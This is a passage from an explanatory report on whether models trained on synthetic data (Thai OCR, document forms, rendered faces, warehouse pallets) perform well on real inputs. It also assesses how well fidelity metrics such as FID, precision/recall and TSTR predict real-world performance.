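The comparison may somewhat exaggerate the advantage of real pages, because Pipatanakul used Azure OCR, a commercial text reader, instead of human transcribers to produce both the labels for the real training pages and the test answers. A language model then tidied the output, with a different model used for each set. A model trained on the real pages may therefore have learned some of Azure OCR's quirks, which would be marked correct in the test.

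The median of 1.82 percent for synthetic pages also depended on the training method. When Pipatanakul trained on separate blocks of text cut from the pages, the synthetic Thai pages gave a median of 15.59 percent on print and the synthetic English pages 5.52 percent. The cause of this reversal is unknown. The result is a reason not to treat 1.82 percent as typical of synthetic pages, even for Thai print.

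### Handwriting: synthetic origin or missing coverage

Training on synthetic or real Thai print gave nearly the same median error rate on handwriting, 36.27 and 36.14 percent respectively. Adding real handwritten pages to the training data lowered the rate to 26.05 percent. This suggests that the main problem was the lack of handwriting in the training data, not the use of synthetic print.

Results on another 200 notebook pages, which Pipatanakul chose for their legibility, support this less clearly. The median error rate was 32.98 percent with real print and 38.77 percent with synthetic print, so real printed pages apparently taught the model something about clear handwriting that redrawn ones didn't. But adding real handwriting again helped more, lowering the rate to 20.79 percent.

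An older experiment shows that a model trained on real data can fail in the same way. Tomoiagă, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Field typing for improved recognition on heterogeneous handwritten forms*, wanted to read European Accident Statements, the forms that drivers fill in after a collision. These forms are hard to read because drivers cram their writing into small boxes and write over the printed lines, and insurers often receive poor scans or faxes of carbon copies. The researchers trained a network on a public collection of real handwritten French letters. Its character error rate was 8 percent on other documents from that collection and 71 percent on the accident forms.

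They then trained on synthetic fields, which a program filled with made-up names, dates and number plates in 800 fonts that resemble handwriting. The error rate fell to 52 percent, and to 46 percent when they also told the network what each box should contain, such as a date or a telephone number. It fell to 23 percent when they also distorted the writing, added noise and pasted it onto a blank form so that it overlapped the printed lines. Even the crudest synthetic version led to fewer errors than training on the real letters. This agrees with the Ben-David bound, which depends on how much two sources differ and not on whether either is synthetic.

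The experiment is a success for synthetic training, but the system was still far from reliable. Even in its best version, 69 percent of the fields contained at least one mistake. The researchers knew this because they had transcribed about 4,200 fields from 86 real forms by hand. They monitored training with synthetic data in 100 fonts that the network hadn't seen, which could show whether it coped with a new font but not with a faxed carbon copy.

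The easy way to add missing handwriting to synthetic pages is to use a handwriting font, but a font normally draws every copy of a letter identically, while a person's letters vary. Pipatanakul measured how much this matters by rendering the handwriting on the same pages twice, once in fonts and once with individual characters cut from real handwriting. Starting from the synthetic English pages, the fonts lowered the median on the notebooks from 43.99 to 38.65 percent, and the real characters lowered it to 37.91. The difference was larger on the more legible notebooks, where the median was 34.84 percent with fonts and 30.66 percent with real characters.

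Missing coverage and synthetic origin therefore partly overlap as explanations. Adding handwriting to a synthetic set clearly helps, but synthetic handwriting lacks some of the variation of real handwriting, and print is easier to imitate. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in *Docs2Synth*, when they trained a system on machine-written questions about real scanned documents. The benefit was most noticeable on printed financial forms, and they think this is because their synthetic samples captured print more faithfully.

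### A competitive synthetic-only reader

Pipatanakul used these findings to build a complete Thai reader without any labelled pages from real Thai documents. He started from PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, the Baidu model that did well on photographed pages, and trained it on 45,723 synthetic pages with varied fonts and layouts. These included filled-in forms and handwriting that a program assembled from real characters. Some of the characters came from the same notebook collection as the test pages, but were written by other people.

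Training cut the median error rate on printed pages from 6.64 to 1.24 percent. On handwriting, the rate fell from 74.87 to 20.55 percent, below the 26.05 percent of the earlier model trained on real handwriting. The two models have different bases, so this doesn't prove that synthetic handwriting is better, but it does show that a team without labelled real pages can greatly reduce errors.

The reader also beat Typhoon OCR, a Thai system with nearly eight times as many parameters, on all five test sets. On handwriting, it came close to a newer version of Typhoon, which had a median error rate of 19.36 percent. On SEA-DocBench, a benchmark from another research group, the reader's median error rate was 4.86 percent, compared with 5.51 percent for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. These results are evidence against the claim that models trained only on synthetic data inevitably fail on real documents.

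The reader isn't safe to use on handwritten claim forms. Its error rate of 20.55 percent on handwritten notebooks means it got roughly one character in five wrong. If the errors fell independently, it would read an eight-digit reference number entirely correctly about one time in six. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a median error rate of 11.29 percent on the same notebooks, so a better system could read much of the writing. The reader's mean error rate on printed pages was also 14.75 percent, because it still read some pages very badly. Pipatanakul could report these errors because the tests used real documents, even though the training did not.

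### Receipts, forms and page layout

Many office systems have to do more than transcribe. They may need to find the total on a receipt, or tell a page's headings from its tables. *DocDjinn* covers several such tasks, with 1,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents for each real data set that it imitates. Averaged over all the tasks and models, training on synthetic documents alone gave a score of 51 out of 100, compared with 72 for training on the full set of real ones. Results varied enormously between tasks. The table shows five of the tasks, along with the results of training on just 100 real documents.

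| Task | All real documents | 100 real documents | Synthetic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents (DocVQA) | 71.5 | 43.6 | 66.0 |
| Items in charity reports (KLC) | 46.1 | 37.8 | 43.2 |
| Items on receipts (CORD) | 95.9 | 90.4 | 58.8 |
| Items on scanned forms (FUNSD) | 88.6 | 87.5 | 49.1 |
| Page layout (DocLayNet) | 49.7 | 13.8 | 10.4 |

Training on thousands of synthetic pages worked far better than training on 100 real ones for answering questions about documents, but for receipts and scanned forms, 100 real documents beat the whole synthetic set by more than 30 points. A team could not have told from the synthetic documents alone which kind of data would work better for its task.

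The researchers attribute the gap on receipts largely to image quality. The real receipts are phone photographs with blur and uneven lighting, while the synthetic ones are clean. Image quality can't be the whole explanation, because the language model BERT takes only text as input and also fell 45 points behind on the receipts. The synthetic receipts probably also differed from the real ones in their wording or in how the items were labelled.

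The scanned forms give better evidence of a visual problem. The researchers also tested LiLT, a model that uses the text and its position on the page but not the image. LayoutLMv3, which does use the image, scored 15 points higher than LiLT when both were trained on real forms, but both scored 49 when trained on synthetic forms. The models differ in other ways, but the clean synthetic images seem to have taught LayoutLMv3 almost nothing useful about how real forms look.

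The gap of about 40 points on page layout is harder to interpret. The researchers inspected the synthetic-trained model's predictions and found them reasonable, and they blame the low scores on inconsistent labels. For instance, a generator and a human annotator might draw the box around the same table differently, and the model would lose points for following the generator. A gap between synthetic and real scores doesn't always mean that the model can't do the task, so it is a reason to look at the errors.

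Synthetic handwriting had mixed effects. The researchers picked out 103 test questions that depend on handwritten text, and added synthetic documents to a full set of real training data. BERT's score rose from 48 to 51, while LayoutLMv3's fell from 59 to 58. They conclude that the synthetic handwriting has recognisable content but doesn't look like real writing. This is plausible and matches the Thai result on fonts, but a one-point drop on 103 questions is very weak evidence.

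### Mixing real and synthetic pages

*DocDjinn* also estimates how much it helps to add a small amount of real data to synthetic data. Training on 100 real documents gave an average score of 50, about the same as training on synthetic documents alone. Training on both gave 63, or 87 percent of the score with all the real documents. A team that can label 100 real documents therefore has good reason to train on them, although it would also need some real documents for testing.

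Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. Adding synthetic images to a training set usually means training for longer, and a synthetic image made from a real test image may leak test data into training. *Open Annotations and Synthetic Data for Field Localisation in Indian Bank Cheques* (2026) describes precautions against both problems. The researchers had only 85 real cheques for training. They discarded 41 synthetic cheques made from real ones in the validation or test data, and added the other 194. They also trained a second model on only the 85 real cheques, for as many steps as the mixed model, so that any advantage of the mixed model would have to come from the synthetic cheques rather than from longer training. All the test images were real.

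Some of the strongest recent document readers are also trained on a mixture of real and synthetic pages. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) trained the model in *OCRia-1 Technical Report* on 82,943 real pages, including old scans and handwritten manuscripts, and 18,036 synthetic ones. They used synthetic pages for material that is scarce or hard to label accurately, such as very long tables, and wrote that real documents "best represent what the model will see in use". The model had the highest overall score on all four benchmarks in their comparison.

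*OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar division of work between real and synthetic pages for another leading reader. Real pages supply natural layouts, varied scan quality and visual noise, while synthetic pages supply rare and difficult structures. The report warns that synthetic pages may lack realism if generated naively. To make its own, the team turned difficult examples from failure cases into templates and had an AI agent expand each template into a varied set of pages.

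Neither team reports training the same model on synthetic pages alone, so their choices are evidence of what experienced developers prefer, but they don't show how much the real pages helped. Both teams also wanted a single model that could read almost any document, which a benefits office may not need. If an office uses one standard form, a generator could cover much more of what its model has to read.

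Still, a developer can protect customers' records without training only on synthetic data. Rangapur and colleagues kept their customers' documents out of the OCRia-1 training set and took its real pages from public sources such as government reports, company filings, scientific articles and library archives.

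## Experiments in other fields: where synthetic-only training works and where it does not

The document experiments differ in language, model and test set, so it is hard to say why synthetic training worked in one and failed in another. Face research allows a cleaner comparison because Microsoft researchers used much the same rendering method for two tasks. Training on rendered faces worked at least as well as training on real ones for finding the eyes, nose and mouth in a photograph, but it led to about three times as many mistakes in deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

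### Finding the parts of a face

In *Fake it till you make it*, Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues (2021) trained models on 100,000 rendered faces. Their program starts from a 3D model of an average head and picks a face shape, expression, skin, hair, clothes and lighting at random. The program draws heavily on real people. The researchers scanned 511 heads to learn how face shapes vary, and derived about 27,000 expressions from annotated photographs. Artists made the hair and clothes by hand, including 512 hairstyles.

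One task was to place 68 points on a face, for example at the corners of the mouth. In the table, the error is the average distance between the predicted and correct points, as a percentage of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes. A photograph counts as a failure if its error is above 10 percent. All the test photographs are real.

| Training data | Error, ordinary photos | Error, difficult photos | Failures in 600 other photos |
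|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 3.37 | 5.77 | 7 |
| Rendered faces | 3.09 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Rendered, without hair or clothes | 3.36 | 5.37 | 13 |
| Rendered, without random distortions | 4.25 | 7.87 | 24 |
| Rendered, without label adaptation | 5.61 | 8.43 | 28 |

The complete rendered set beat the real one on every measure. The two were nearly equal on a second task, labelling each pixel as a feature such as skin, nose or hair. Models trained on rendered faces scored 92.0, against 91.6 for those trained on real faces, on a collection with 2,000 real training images. On a collection with about 18,000, they scored 90.1 against 90.9. This is strong evidence that synthetic-only training can work on real inputs.

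The lower rows of the table show how much the result depended on details of the training data. Failures rose from 3 to 13 without hair and clothes, and to 24 without random blur, noise, rotation and similar distortions. The researchers could measure these effects because they tested on real photographs. A team that trained and tested only on rendered bald heads would have seen no reason to add hair.

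Leaving out label adaptation hurt the results most. People who mark a jawline on a photograph follow the visible outline of the face, whereas the renderer marks points on the 3D jaw, which can appear elsewhere when the head turns. Wood and colleagues trained a small second network to convert the model's points into the positions that human annotators would have chosen. They still needed some human annotations of real photographs to train this network, although it never received the images themselves. Without it, rendered faces would have seemed much worse than real ones as training data, even though the underlying model was the same. The low page-layout scores in *DocDjinn* may have a similar cause.

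### Depth and outlines

In *DAViD*, Saleh, Aliakbarian and colleagues (2025) extended Microsoft's approach to whole bodies. They rendered 300,000 images of people and trained models to estimate the distance to each pixel, the direction each surface faces, and the person's outline. Rendering has an advantage here because nobody can label distances by hand in an ordinary photograph.

On two collections of real images, Saleh and colleagues' larger model had an average depth error of 0.191, compared with 0.312 for a Sapiens model of the same size. The largest Sapiens model had a slightly lower error, 0.170, but it has six times as many parameters. The Sapiens developers pretrained their models on 300 million real images and then fine-tuned them for depth on synthetic ones. The comparison therefore suggests that better rendering can make up for a great deal of pretraining, but it doesn't compare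 synthetic labels with real ones. Saleh and colleagues also don't say whether they started from an encoder pretrained on real photographs.

The result is impressive, but it is weak evidence of how well the model works on different people, because the two collections contain 3,467 test images of only ten people. The researchers found that on other photographs the models sometimes mistook tattoos and printed patterns for bumps or folds. When an adult's hand held a baby, the depth model placed the hand much too close to the camera. The researchers expect that more varied renderings would prevent many such failures. This is plausible, but someone must first notice the failures in real photographs.

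Rendering quality also mattered. The same network had a depth error of 0.253 on one collection of real images when trained on the team's own renderings, and 0.495 when trained on about as many renderings of coarser 3D body scans.

For outlines, Saleh and colleagues could compare synthetic and real training data directly. On one set of real portraits, the error was 14.83 after training only on rendered people, 12.30 after training only on real portraits, and 9.12 after training on rendered people and then real portraits. They attribute part of the synthetic-only model's higher error to differences in how the outline is defined, such as whether it includes an object in someone's hand.

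### Recognising a person

A model that finds the corners of a mouth can ignore most of what makes one face different from another. A face recognition model has to learn those differences, as well as how much one person's appearance can change between two photographs.

Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Faces*, reviewed 25 synthetic data sets for face recognition and collected published scores on five tests of whether two real photographs show the same person. The models in the table all have the same basic design, but the scores come from different studies, so small differences mean little.

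| Training set | How developers made it | Images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | Real photographs from the web | 0.49 million | 94.70% |
| VariFace | Generative model | 0.5 million | 94.11% |
| VariFace, larger version | Generative model | 6 million | 95.67% |
| Digi2Real | Rendering, then a generative model | 0.4 million | 88.13% |
| DigiFace-1M | Rendering | 0.5 million | 83.45% |
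| SynFace | Older generative model | 0.5 million | 67.89% |

Microsoft used its rendering method to make DigiFace-1M, a set of 1.2 million images of about 110,000 invented people. Its developers needed to scan only 511 real people, who had consented. Yet a model trained on half a million of the images was wrong on nearly 17 percent of face pairs, compared with 5 percent for a model trained on real photographs. Training on all 1.2 million images raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

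The rendered set was 4 points behind the real one on the easiest test, and 18 points behind on a test whose photographs of the same person are 30 years apart. The second gap is probably larger because a renderer can easily turn a head or dim a light, but its developers had no recordings of how individual faces age. A developer who used only the easiest test would have missed most of the problem, even though that test uses real photographs.

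Digi2Real passed rendered faces through a generative model trained on real photographs. Accuracy rose by almost 5 points, although the set also contained twice as many invented people. Training on VariFace gave accuracy within a point of training on real photographs, and its larger version gave higher accuracy than the real photographs did.

That larger version has about twelve times as many images as CASIA-WebFace, which is small by current standards. On the three tests for which Borsukiewicz and colleagues could compare larger sets, training on 6 million VariFace images gave 97.2 percent accuracy, while training on 5.8 million real photographs gave 98.7 percent. The synthetic set therefore led to roughly twice as many errors. This is still a strong result for developers who don't want to train on millions of faces collected without consent, but it doesn't support the claim that synthetic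 faces have caught up with real ones in general.

Competitions have given similar results. *Second FRCSyn-onGoing* (DeAndres-Tame, Tolosana and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which teams could train on synthetic faces alone or combine them with real faces from CASIA-WebFace. The organisers scored every entry on real photographs, including faces with masks and sunglasses. In the first edition, according to Borsukiewicz and colleagues, the best results came from mixing real and synthetic faces. In the second, where teams could use any generator, some models trained only on synthetic faces beat models trained on real data.

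Another competition, *SDFR* (2024), was stricter. Teams could not use real photographs labelled by person, or synthetic sets whose generators had learned from such photographs. The winners trained on 1.7 million images and did only slightly better than an existing synthetic set's creators had done with half a million. This suggests that recent generators succeed partly because they learned from real photographs labelled by person, although the generators available in 2024 were also weaker than the latest ones.

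SynFace is the clearest example of a synthetic test hiding a failure. Its developers' model was 99.98 percent accurate on a synthetic test they built themselves. Other researchers later trained a model on SynFace and tested it on the real photographs that the synthetic test imitated. That model got about one pair in seven wrong. The generator could produce only about 500 distinct people, according to a study that Borsukiewicz and colleagues cite. A test from the same generator would share that limitation.

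The developers also could not have relied on how realistic the faces looked. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe the images in the IDNet set as highly realistic, but training on it gave an average accuracy of only 79 percent. Training on another set, CemiFace, gave 92 percent, although its faces are quite distorted. CemiFace's developers had deliberately made pictures of the same person less alike, so the model had to learn what stays the same. Many synthetic face sets and handwriting fonts lack this variety.

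### Finding pallets in a warehouse

In *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance*, Bay, von Marcard and Fazlija (2025) imitated a small company that needs software to find pallets in photographs. They took 220 photographs in a warehouse and used 160 for training. They also rendered three sets of 500 images, at about two hours per set on one computer. One set was realistic, one mixed realistic scenes with odd textures and lighting, and one was deliberately random, with televisions, wheelchairs and surfaces covered in animal fur.

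The detector had already learned from a large collection of real photographs of everyday objects, but fine-tuning it on rendered images alone still worked poorly. On ordinary photographs from the warehouse, the best synthetic-only models did better than a model fine-tuned on 16 real photographs, but worse than those fine-tuned on 80 or 160.

The random images gave the best synthetic-only results on another test, of pallets with unusual colours and positions. This supports domain randomisation, although models trained on real photographs still did better overall. A small set of real photographs can also be too narrow. The model trained on 16 real photographs scored 0.64 on ordinary photographs but 0.47 on the unusual ones, where 1 is perfect.

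Combining rendered and real images helped most when there were few real photographs. Training on rendered images first and real ones afterwards generally worked better than mixing them from the start. But each test had only 20 photographs, all from one site, and some of the improvements were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The experiment is evidence that 500 quickly made renderings can't replace real photographs, but it is weaker evidence that renderings in general can't.

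Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider research in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* and reached similar conclusions. Several studies found that adding variety to synthetic images helps more than making them look realistic. Others found that adding a few real images substantially improves a detector trained on synthetic images.

Nobody is sure why so few real images help so much. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that the real images may correct shortcuts a model learned from flaws in the renderings. They cite a study that found that detectors trained on synthetic and real images differ mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features such as edges into larger patterns. If so, a few real images might be enough to change how the model combines features it has already learned. This would also fit the results on chemical drawings,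 where a small share of real training images removed most of the gap.

The review also makes a good case for synthetic tests. A developer can change only the fog or the lighting and see exactly how that affects the detector, or create dangerous scenes too rare to photograph. Some research suggests that simulated tests reproduce many of the trends in real ones. Hofmeijer and colleagues add that such conclusions depend on how well the simulation represents real conditions.

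### Conditions under which the gap closes

In these studies, the most successful generators used a lot of real material. Wood and colleagues used scans and expressions, and the best generators for face recognition were trained on photographs. The synthetic-only Thai reader in the previous section also used characters cut from real handwriting. When developers say they trained a good model without real data, the real data usually went into the generator instead.

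The task matters too. Rendered data worked well for tasks that depended on what faces or bodies have in common, such as locating the jaw or estimating how far a shoulder is from the camera. The shape of a head and the behaviour of light are regular enough for a program to reproduce. Rendered data worked much less well for tasks that depended on how one person changes over decades.

Variety in the real inputs can favour either real or synthetic training data. The pallet detector's real training photographs came from the one warehouse where it had to work, so they matched the ordinary test photographs very closely. A general set of renderings has a better chance when the inputs vary widely and the developer's real examples cover only a small part of that range. But wide variety is also harder for developers to anticipate, and Hofmeijer and colleagues doubt that the gap between synthetic and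 real data can ever be closed completely, because some real variation is unpredictable.

A base model that has seen real data is not always enough. It wasn't for the pallet detector or for the models that read chemical drawings.

Effort may explain some of the remaining difference. Wood and colleagues estimate that rendering 100,000 faces cost about $7,200 in computing time, and say that building such a system takes considerable expertise and investment. The pallet team rendered 500 images on a personal computer. No study varies all these conditions separately, so how much each one contributes is unknown, but real material in the generator seems the most important.

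### What carries over to forms

Finding the boxes on a benefits form is similar to finding the parts of a face, but a benefits office has an advantage over the face researchers because it knows exactly what its blank form looks like. A careful developer who renders the form at many angles, with shadows, folds and scanner noise, has a good chance of matching the results of training on real data for that task. The same probably applies to the printed text.

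What claimants write in the boxes is much harder to render. A program can imitate ink on paper, but a developer can't work out from physics that someone will answer two questions in one box, cross out a date and put the new one in the margin, or write "see attached letter". The developer has to guess or observe these human decisions. For faces, Wood and colleagues mostly relied on observation. They took expressions from photographs of real people, and used an animator's work to add extreme ones that the photographs didn't capture.

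A form developer could do something similar without using any claimant's records. Several hundred volunteers could fill in the form with invented details, and the developer could use their handwriting and mistakes in the generator. This would be far better than using fonts, but volunteers might write more neatly than claimants, as on the invented forms in the South African maternity study. Someone copying made-up details also has no reason to squeeze a complicated work history into a box too small for it.

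Forms have their own version of the jawline problem. When a claimant crosses out "12" and writes "15" above it, one office may want only the final answer and another may want both. A renderer labels the correction by whatever rule its developer chose, so a model trained on those labels could read the handwriting perfectly and still give the office the wrong output. To check for this, the developer would need at least a few real forms, labeled as the office's own staff would record them.

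## Studies of fidelity metrics: whether they predict performance on real inputs

Fidelity metrics measure how closely synthetic records resemble real ones, so a developer can use them to quickly check synthetic forms before spending weeks training a form reader. Published tests suggest that these scores can help a developer choose between generators but predict a model's performance on real inputs only moderately well. The metrics also require real records, which a team that trains only on synthetic data may not have.

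### Comparing columns

The simplest metrics compare two tables one column at a time. For a column of categories, *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the real and synthetic shares:

TVD = ½ × Σ |real share − synthetic share|

If 60 percent of real claimants rent their homes and 40 percent own them, while the synthetic data has 70 percent renters and 30 percent owners, the distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10.

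For a column of numbers, such as income, *Risk In Context* (2025) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Here F(x) is the share of claimants who earn x or less, and the distance is the largest difference between the real and synthetic shares at any income:

KS = max over x of |F_real(x) − F_synthetic(x)|

Neither distance measures whether the synthetic data preserves relationships between columns. A generator could match the real distributions of ages and pensions exactly and still give pensions to teenagers. Developers therefore compare correlations as well. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) calculates the correlation between every pair of columns in the real and synthetic tables, then averages the absolute differences between the two tables.

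Even synthetic data that matches the real data on every pair of columns can be unfit for training. Suppose a form has two questions. Half of the claimants answer each one, and answering one makes a claimant no more likely to answer the other. The office sends a letter to anyone who answered exactly one. In a table with a column for each question and a column for the letter, half the rows in every column are "yes", and no two columns are correlated. A generator that fills every cell with "yes" or "no" at random, with equal probability, gets a perfect score on every column and every correlation. But half of its records are wrong about the letter, so a model trained on them could not learn who should get one.

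In *TabStruct*, Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik (2025) describe a similar failure with data about the gravitational forces on a ball. The SMOTE generator outperformed the other generators on conventional metrics, but its records broke most of the physical laws in the data. They propose predicting each column in turn from all the others. This test would expose the coin-tossing generator, because nothing in its table predicts the letters.

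### The Fréchet distance for images

Images have no columns, so developers first pass them through a network pretrained on photographs, which turns each image into a list of numerical features. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the average features μ of the two collections and their covariances Σ, which record how the features vary together:

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_syn‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_syn − 2(Σ_real Σ_syn)^½)

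Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. A lower distance means a closer resemblance.

The formula uses only means and covariances. Suppose the only feature is the slant of the writing, and half the real pages slant 10 degrees left and half slant 10 degrees right. The mean is zero and the standard deviation is 10. A generator whose slants follow a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gets a distance of zero, although about two-thirds of its pages slant less than any real page.

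FID also doesn't measure whether labels are correct. A renderer that drew perfect handwriting but labeled every 7 as a 1 would get the same score as if its labels were correct, but a model trained on its pages would learn to read 7s as 1s.

### Precision, recall and the missing handwriting

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, point out that FID does not distinguish between unrealistic images and a lack of variety. Researchers use precision and recall to measure the two faults separately:

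precision = share of synthetic records that fall within the range of the real ones

recall = share of real records that fall within the range of the synthetic ones

In a hypothetical example, an office has 1,000 real forms, 950 typed and 50 handwritten. A generator imitates the typed forms perfectly but never produces a handwritten one. All of its forms resemble real forms, so its precision is 1.0. Its range includes 950 of the 1,000 real forms, so its recall is 0.95. Both scores are high even though the generator omits handwriting entirely. Recall is an average over all the real forms, so omitting a group that makes up 5 percent of them can't lower it by more than 0.05. If the office calculated recall separately for each type, it would get 1.0 for typed forms and 0 for handwritten ones.

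Ordinary recall has another weakness, which is that it depends only on what a generator can produce and not on how often. A generator that drew one handwritten form in a million could still have perfect recall. To correct this, Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, proposed two refined scores:

α-precision = share of synthetic records inside the smallest region that holds a fraction α of the real ones

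β-recall = share of real records inside the smallest region that holds a fraction β of the synthetic ones

With α at 0.9, the region leaves out the most unusual tenth of the real records. If the two sources match exactly, 90 percent of the synthetic records fall inside it, and the same holds for every other value of α. To get one number, Alaa and colleagues measure how far the score P_α departs from α on average:

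integrated α-precision = 1 − 2 × ∫₀¹ |P_α − α| dα

They calculate integrated β-recall in the same way, and a perfect match gives 1 for both.

One test of the scores used 10,000 generated images of the digits 0 to 9 and replaced more and more of the digits 1 to 9 with zeros. Ordinary precision and recall didn't change until only zeros remained, while integrated β-recall fell steadily. In the hypothetical office, however, integrated β-recall is no more alarming than ordinary recall. When the synthetic data contains no handwriting, β-recall is 0.95 × β at every level of β, so the integrated score is 0.95.

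The third score from Alaa and colleagues is authenticity, the share of synthetic records that are not near-copies of training records. A synthetic record counts as a copy if it is closer to its nearest training record than any other real record is to that training record. Authenticity matters mainly for privacy, but it can also reveal when a generator does well on the other two scores, precision and recall, by copying real records. The winning entry in a competition to generate intensive-care data added noise to real patients' records. It did well on precision and recall but was among the least authentic of the 16 entries.

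Alaa and colleagues also checked whether a developer could use the scores to choose the best generator. They fitted four generators to the records of 99,557 Covid patients in Brazil, trained a model on each generator's output to predict deaths, and tested the models on real patients. They measured performance by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model trained on data from the generator with the best ordinary precision had an AUC of 0.55, compared with 0.79 for the generator with the best integrated α-precision. Ranking all four generators by integrated α-precision also gave the same order as ranking them by AUC. This is encouraging, but a random ordering of four generators would be right one time in 24, and the team that ran the test also invented the score.

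### Telling real from synthetic with a classifier

A developer can also train a classifier to separate real records from synthetic ones, the same idea that Ben-David and colleagues used to estimate divergence. El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues (2022), in *Utility Metrics for Evaluating Synthetic Health Data Generation Methods*, describe a score that uses the classifier's estimated probability p that each record is real. For equal numbers of real and synthetic records, N in total, it is:

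propensity MSE = (1/N) × Σ (p − ½)²

The score is 0 if the classifier can't tell the records apart, because every p is then ½, and 0.25 if it always can.

This metric covers all the columns at once, so it could detect the coin-tossing generator. It is much worse at detecting the missing handwriting. Given the office's 1,000 real forms and 1,000 synthetic ones, the best possible classifier would recognise the 50 handwritten forms as real but could barely distinguish the other real forms from the synthetic ones. It would classify 52.5 percent of the forms correctly, and the score would be about 0.006.

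The classifier can also raise false alarms over harmless differences. Zenith, Zumbrun and colleagues (2025) note in *SDQM* that a complex enough model can in theory separate any two sets of images.

### Train on synthetic, test on real, and its three companions

The metrics so far measure how closely synthetic data resembles real data. Another approach is to train a model for the actual task and measure its performance. The training data and the test data can each be real or synthetic, which gives four arrangements. In the table, the invented office's software misreads 1 percent of typed forms regardless of how it was trained. It misreads 10 percent of handwritten forms if its training data included handwriting, and 40 percent if not.

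| Arrangement | Training data | Test data | Forms misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-real (TRTR) | Real | Real | 1.45% |
| Train on synthetic, test on real (TSTR) | Synthetic | Real | 2.95% |
| Real-synthetic (TRTS) | Real | Synthetic | 1.00% |
| Synthetic-synthetic (TSTS) | Synthetic | Synthetic | 1.00% |

Training on synthetic data raised the error rate on real inputs by 1.5 points (the TSTR rate minus the real-real rate). The synthetic-to-real gap was 1.95 points (the TSTR rate minus the synthetic-synthetic rate). The supplier's 0.2 percent error rate in the benefits office example was a synthetic-synthetic result.

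The real-synthetic arrangement can reveal unrealistic records or wrong labels, because a model trained on real forms will make mistakes on them. Missing handwriting goes undetected because the model is tested only on synthetic forms, which have none. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* adds that a real-synthetic score above the real-real one doesn't mean the synthetic data is better. In the table, the software makes fewer mistakes on the synthetic forms only because they are easier.

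TSTR comes closest to measuring what a synthetic-only team needs to know, but its usefulness depends on how the team will use the synthetic data. *Data Can Speak for Itself* (2025) reports experiments on models trained on a mix of real and synthetic wireless signals. As the amount of synthetic data varied, the TSTR score correlated at only 0.54 with those models' performance, which was not statistically significant with ten data points. A team that wants to supplement its real data should therefore test the mixture it plans to use.

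Like other averages, the TSTR error rate of 2.95 percent also hides the 40 percent rate on handwritten forms.

### Tests with known answers

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, ran six pairs of metrics on simple artificial data for which the right answer was clear, to test whether fidelity metrics measure what their inventors intended. The six included an improved version of precision and recall, Naeem and colleagues' density and coverage, and a pair from Alaa and colleagues that two of the three researchers had helped to invent.

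Even density, the most successful of the twelve metrics, failed 12 of 30 criteria. None of the metrics reliably detected a large difference in one variable when many others were identical. In a benefits office, they could miss a generator that reproduces every field correctly except income. Integrated β-recall failed both checks in which the generator gradually lost whole groups of records, although it had passed the similar test with digits.

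The scores also had no fixed meaning. In some tests with 64 variables, an integrated α-precision of about 0.5 was the best possible score, while with fewer variables the same score indicated bad data. Density should be about 1 for a perfect match, but it sometimes reached 200 for bad data. Many scores still depended on dataset size at around 10,000 records. Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current metric of this type can show whether a generator is good, as opposed to better than another one.

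Critics could object that real data looks nothing like these artificial examples. The researchers reply that a metric that fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones, and that a real data set may contain several of the difficulties at once. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof, but how much a flawed metric can still predict in practice remains an open question.

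### Correlations with performance on real images

Zenith and colleagues examined whether fidelity metrics predict how well object detectors perform on real images. They took three collections with both real and synthetic images, showing aircraft, vehicles and metal parts, and selected hundreds of synthetic subsets with widely varying fidelity scores. They then trained a small detector on each subset and tested it on real images.

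In *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility*, Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) instead collected published results for 21 pairings of a synthetic data set with a real one, from seven families of data including farm scenes, street scenes and medical images of polyps. The table gives some of the correlations between fidelity scores and performance from both studies, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none.

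| Metric | What it compares | Correlation | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-recall | Coverage of the real images | 0.59 | Zenith and colleagues |
| MAUVE | The two collections' features | 0.57 | Zenith and colleagues |
| α-precision | Typicality of the synthetic images | 0.45 | Zenith and colleagues |
| Authenticity | Share of images that aren't near-copies | −0.35 | Zenith and colleagues |
| LPIPS | How alike two images look to a network | 0.59 | Bartkowiak and colleagues |
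| LoFTR | Matching points in two images | 0.55 | Bartkowiak and colleagues |
| DINOv3 | General features of two images | 0.23 | Bartkowiak and colleagues |

A correlation of 0.59 accounts for about a third of the variation in performance, which is useful, but a model can still perform much worse than the metric predicts. Some of the correlations also depended heavily on the images of metal parts. When Bartkowiak and colleagues removed those images, LoFTR's correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.16, and the best of the twelve metrics reached only 0.34. Their overall figures also combine performance scores for different tasks. LPIPS had a correlation of 0.35 in comparisons restricted to data sets within the same family, which are closer to the choice a developer faces.

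These modest figures fit the face-recognition results, where more realistic images did not always make better training data.

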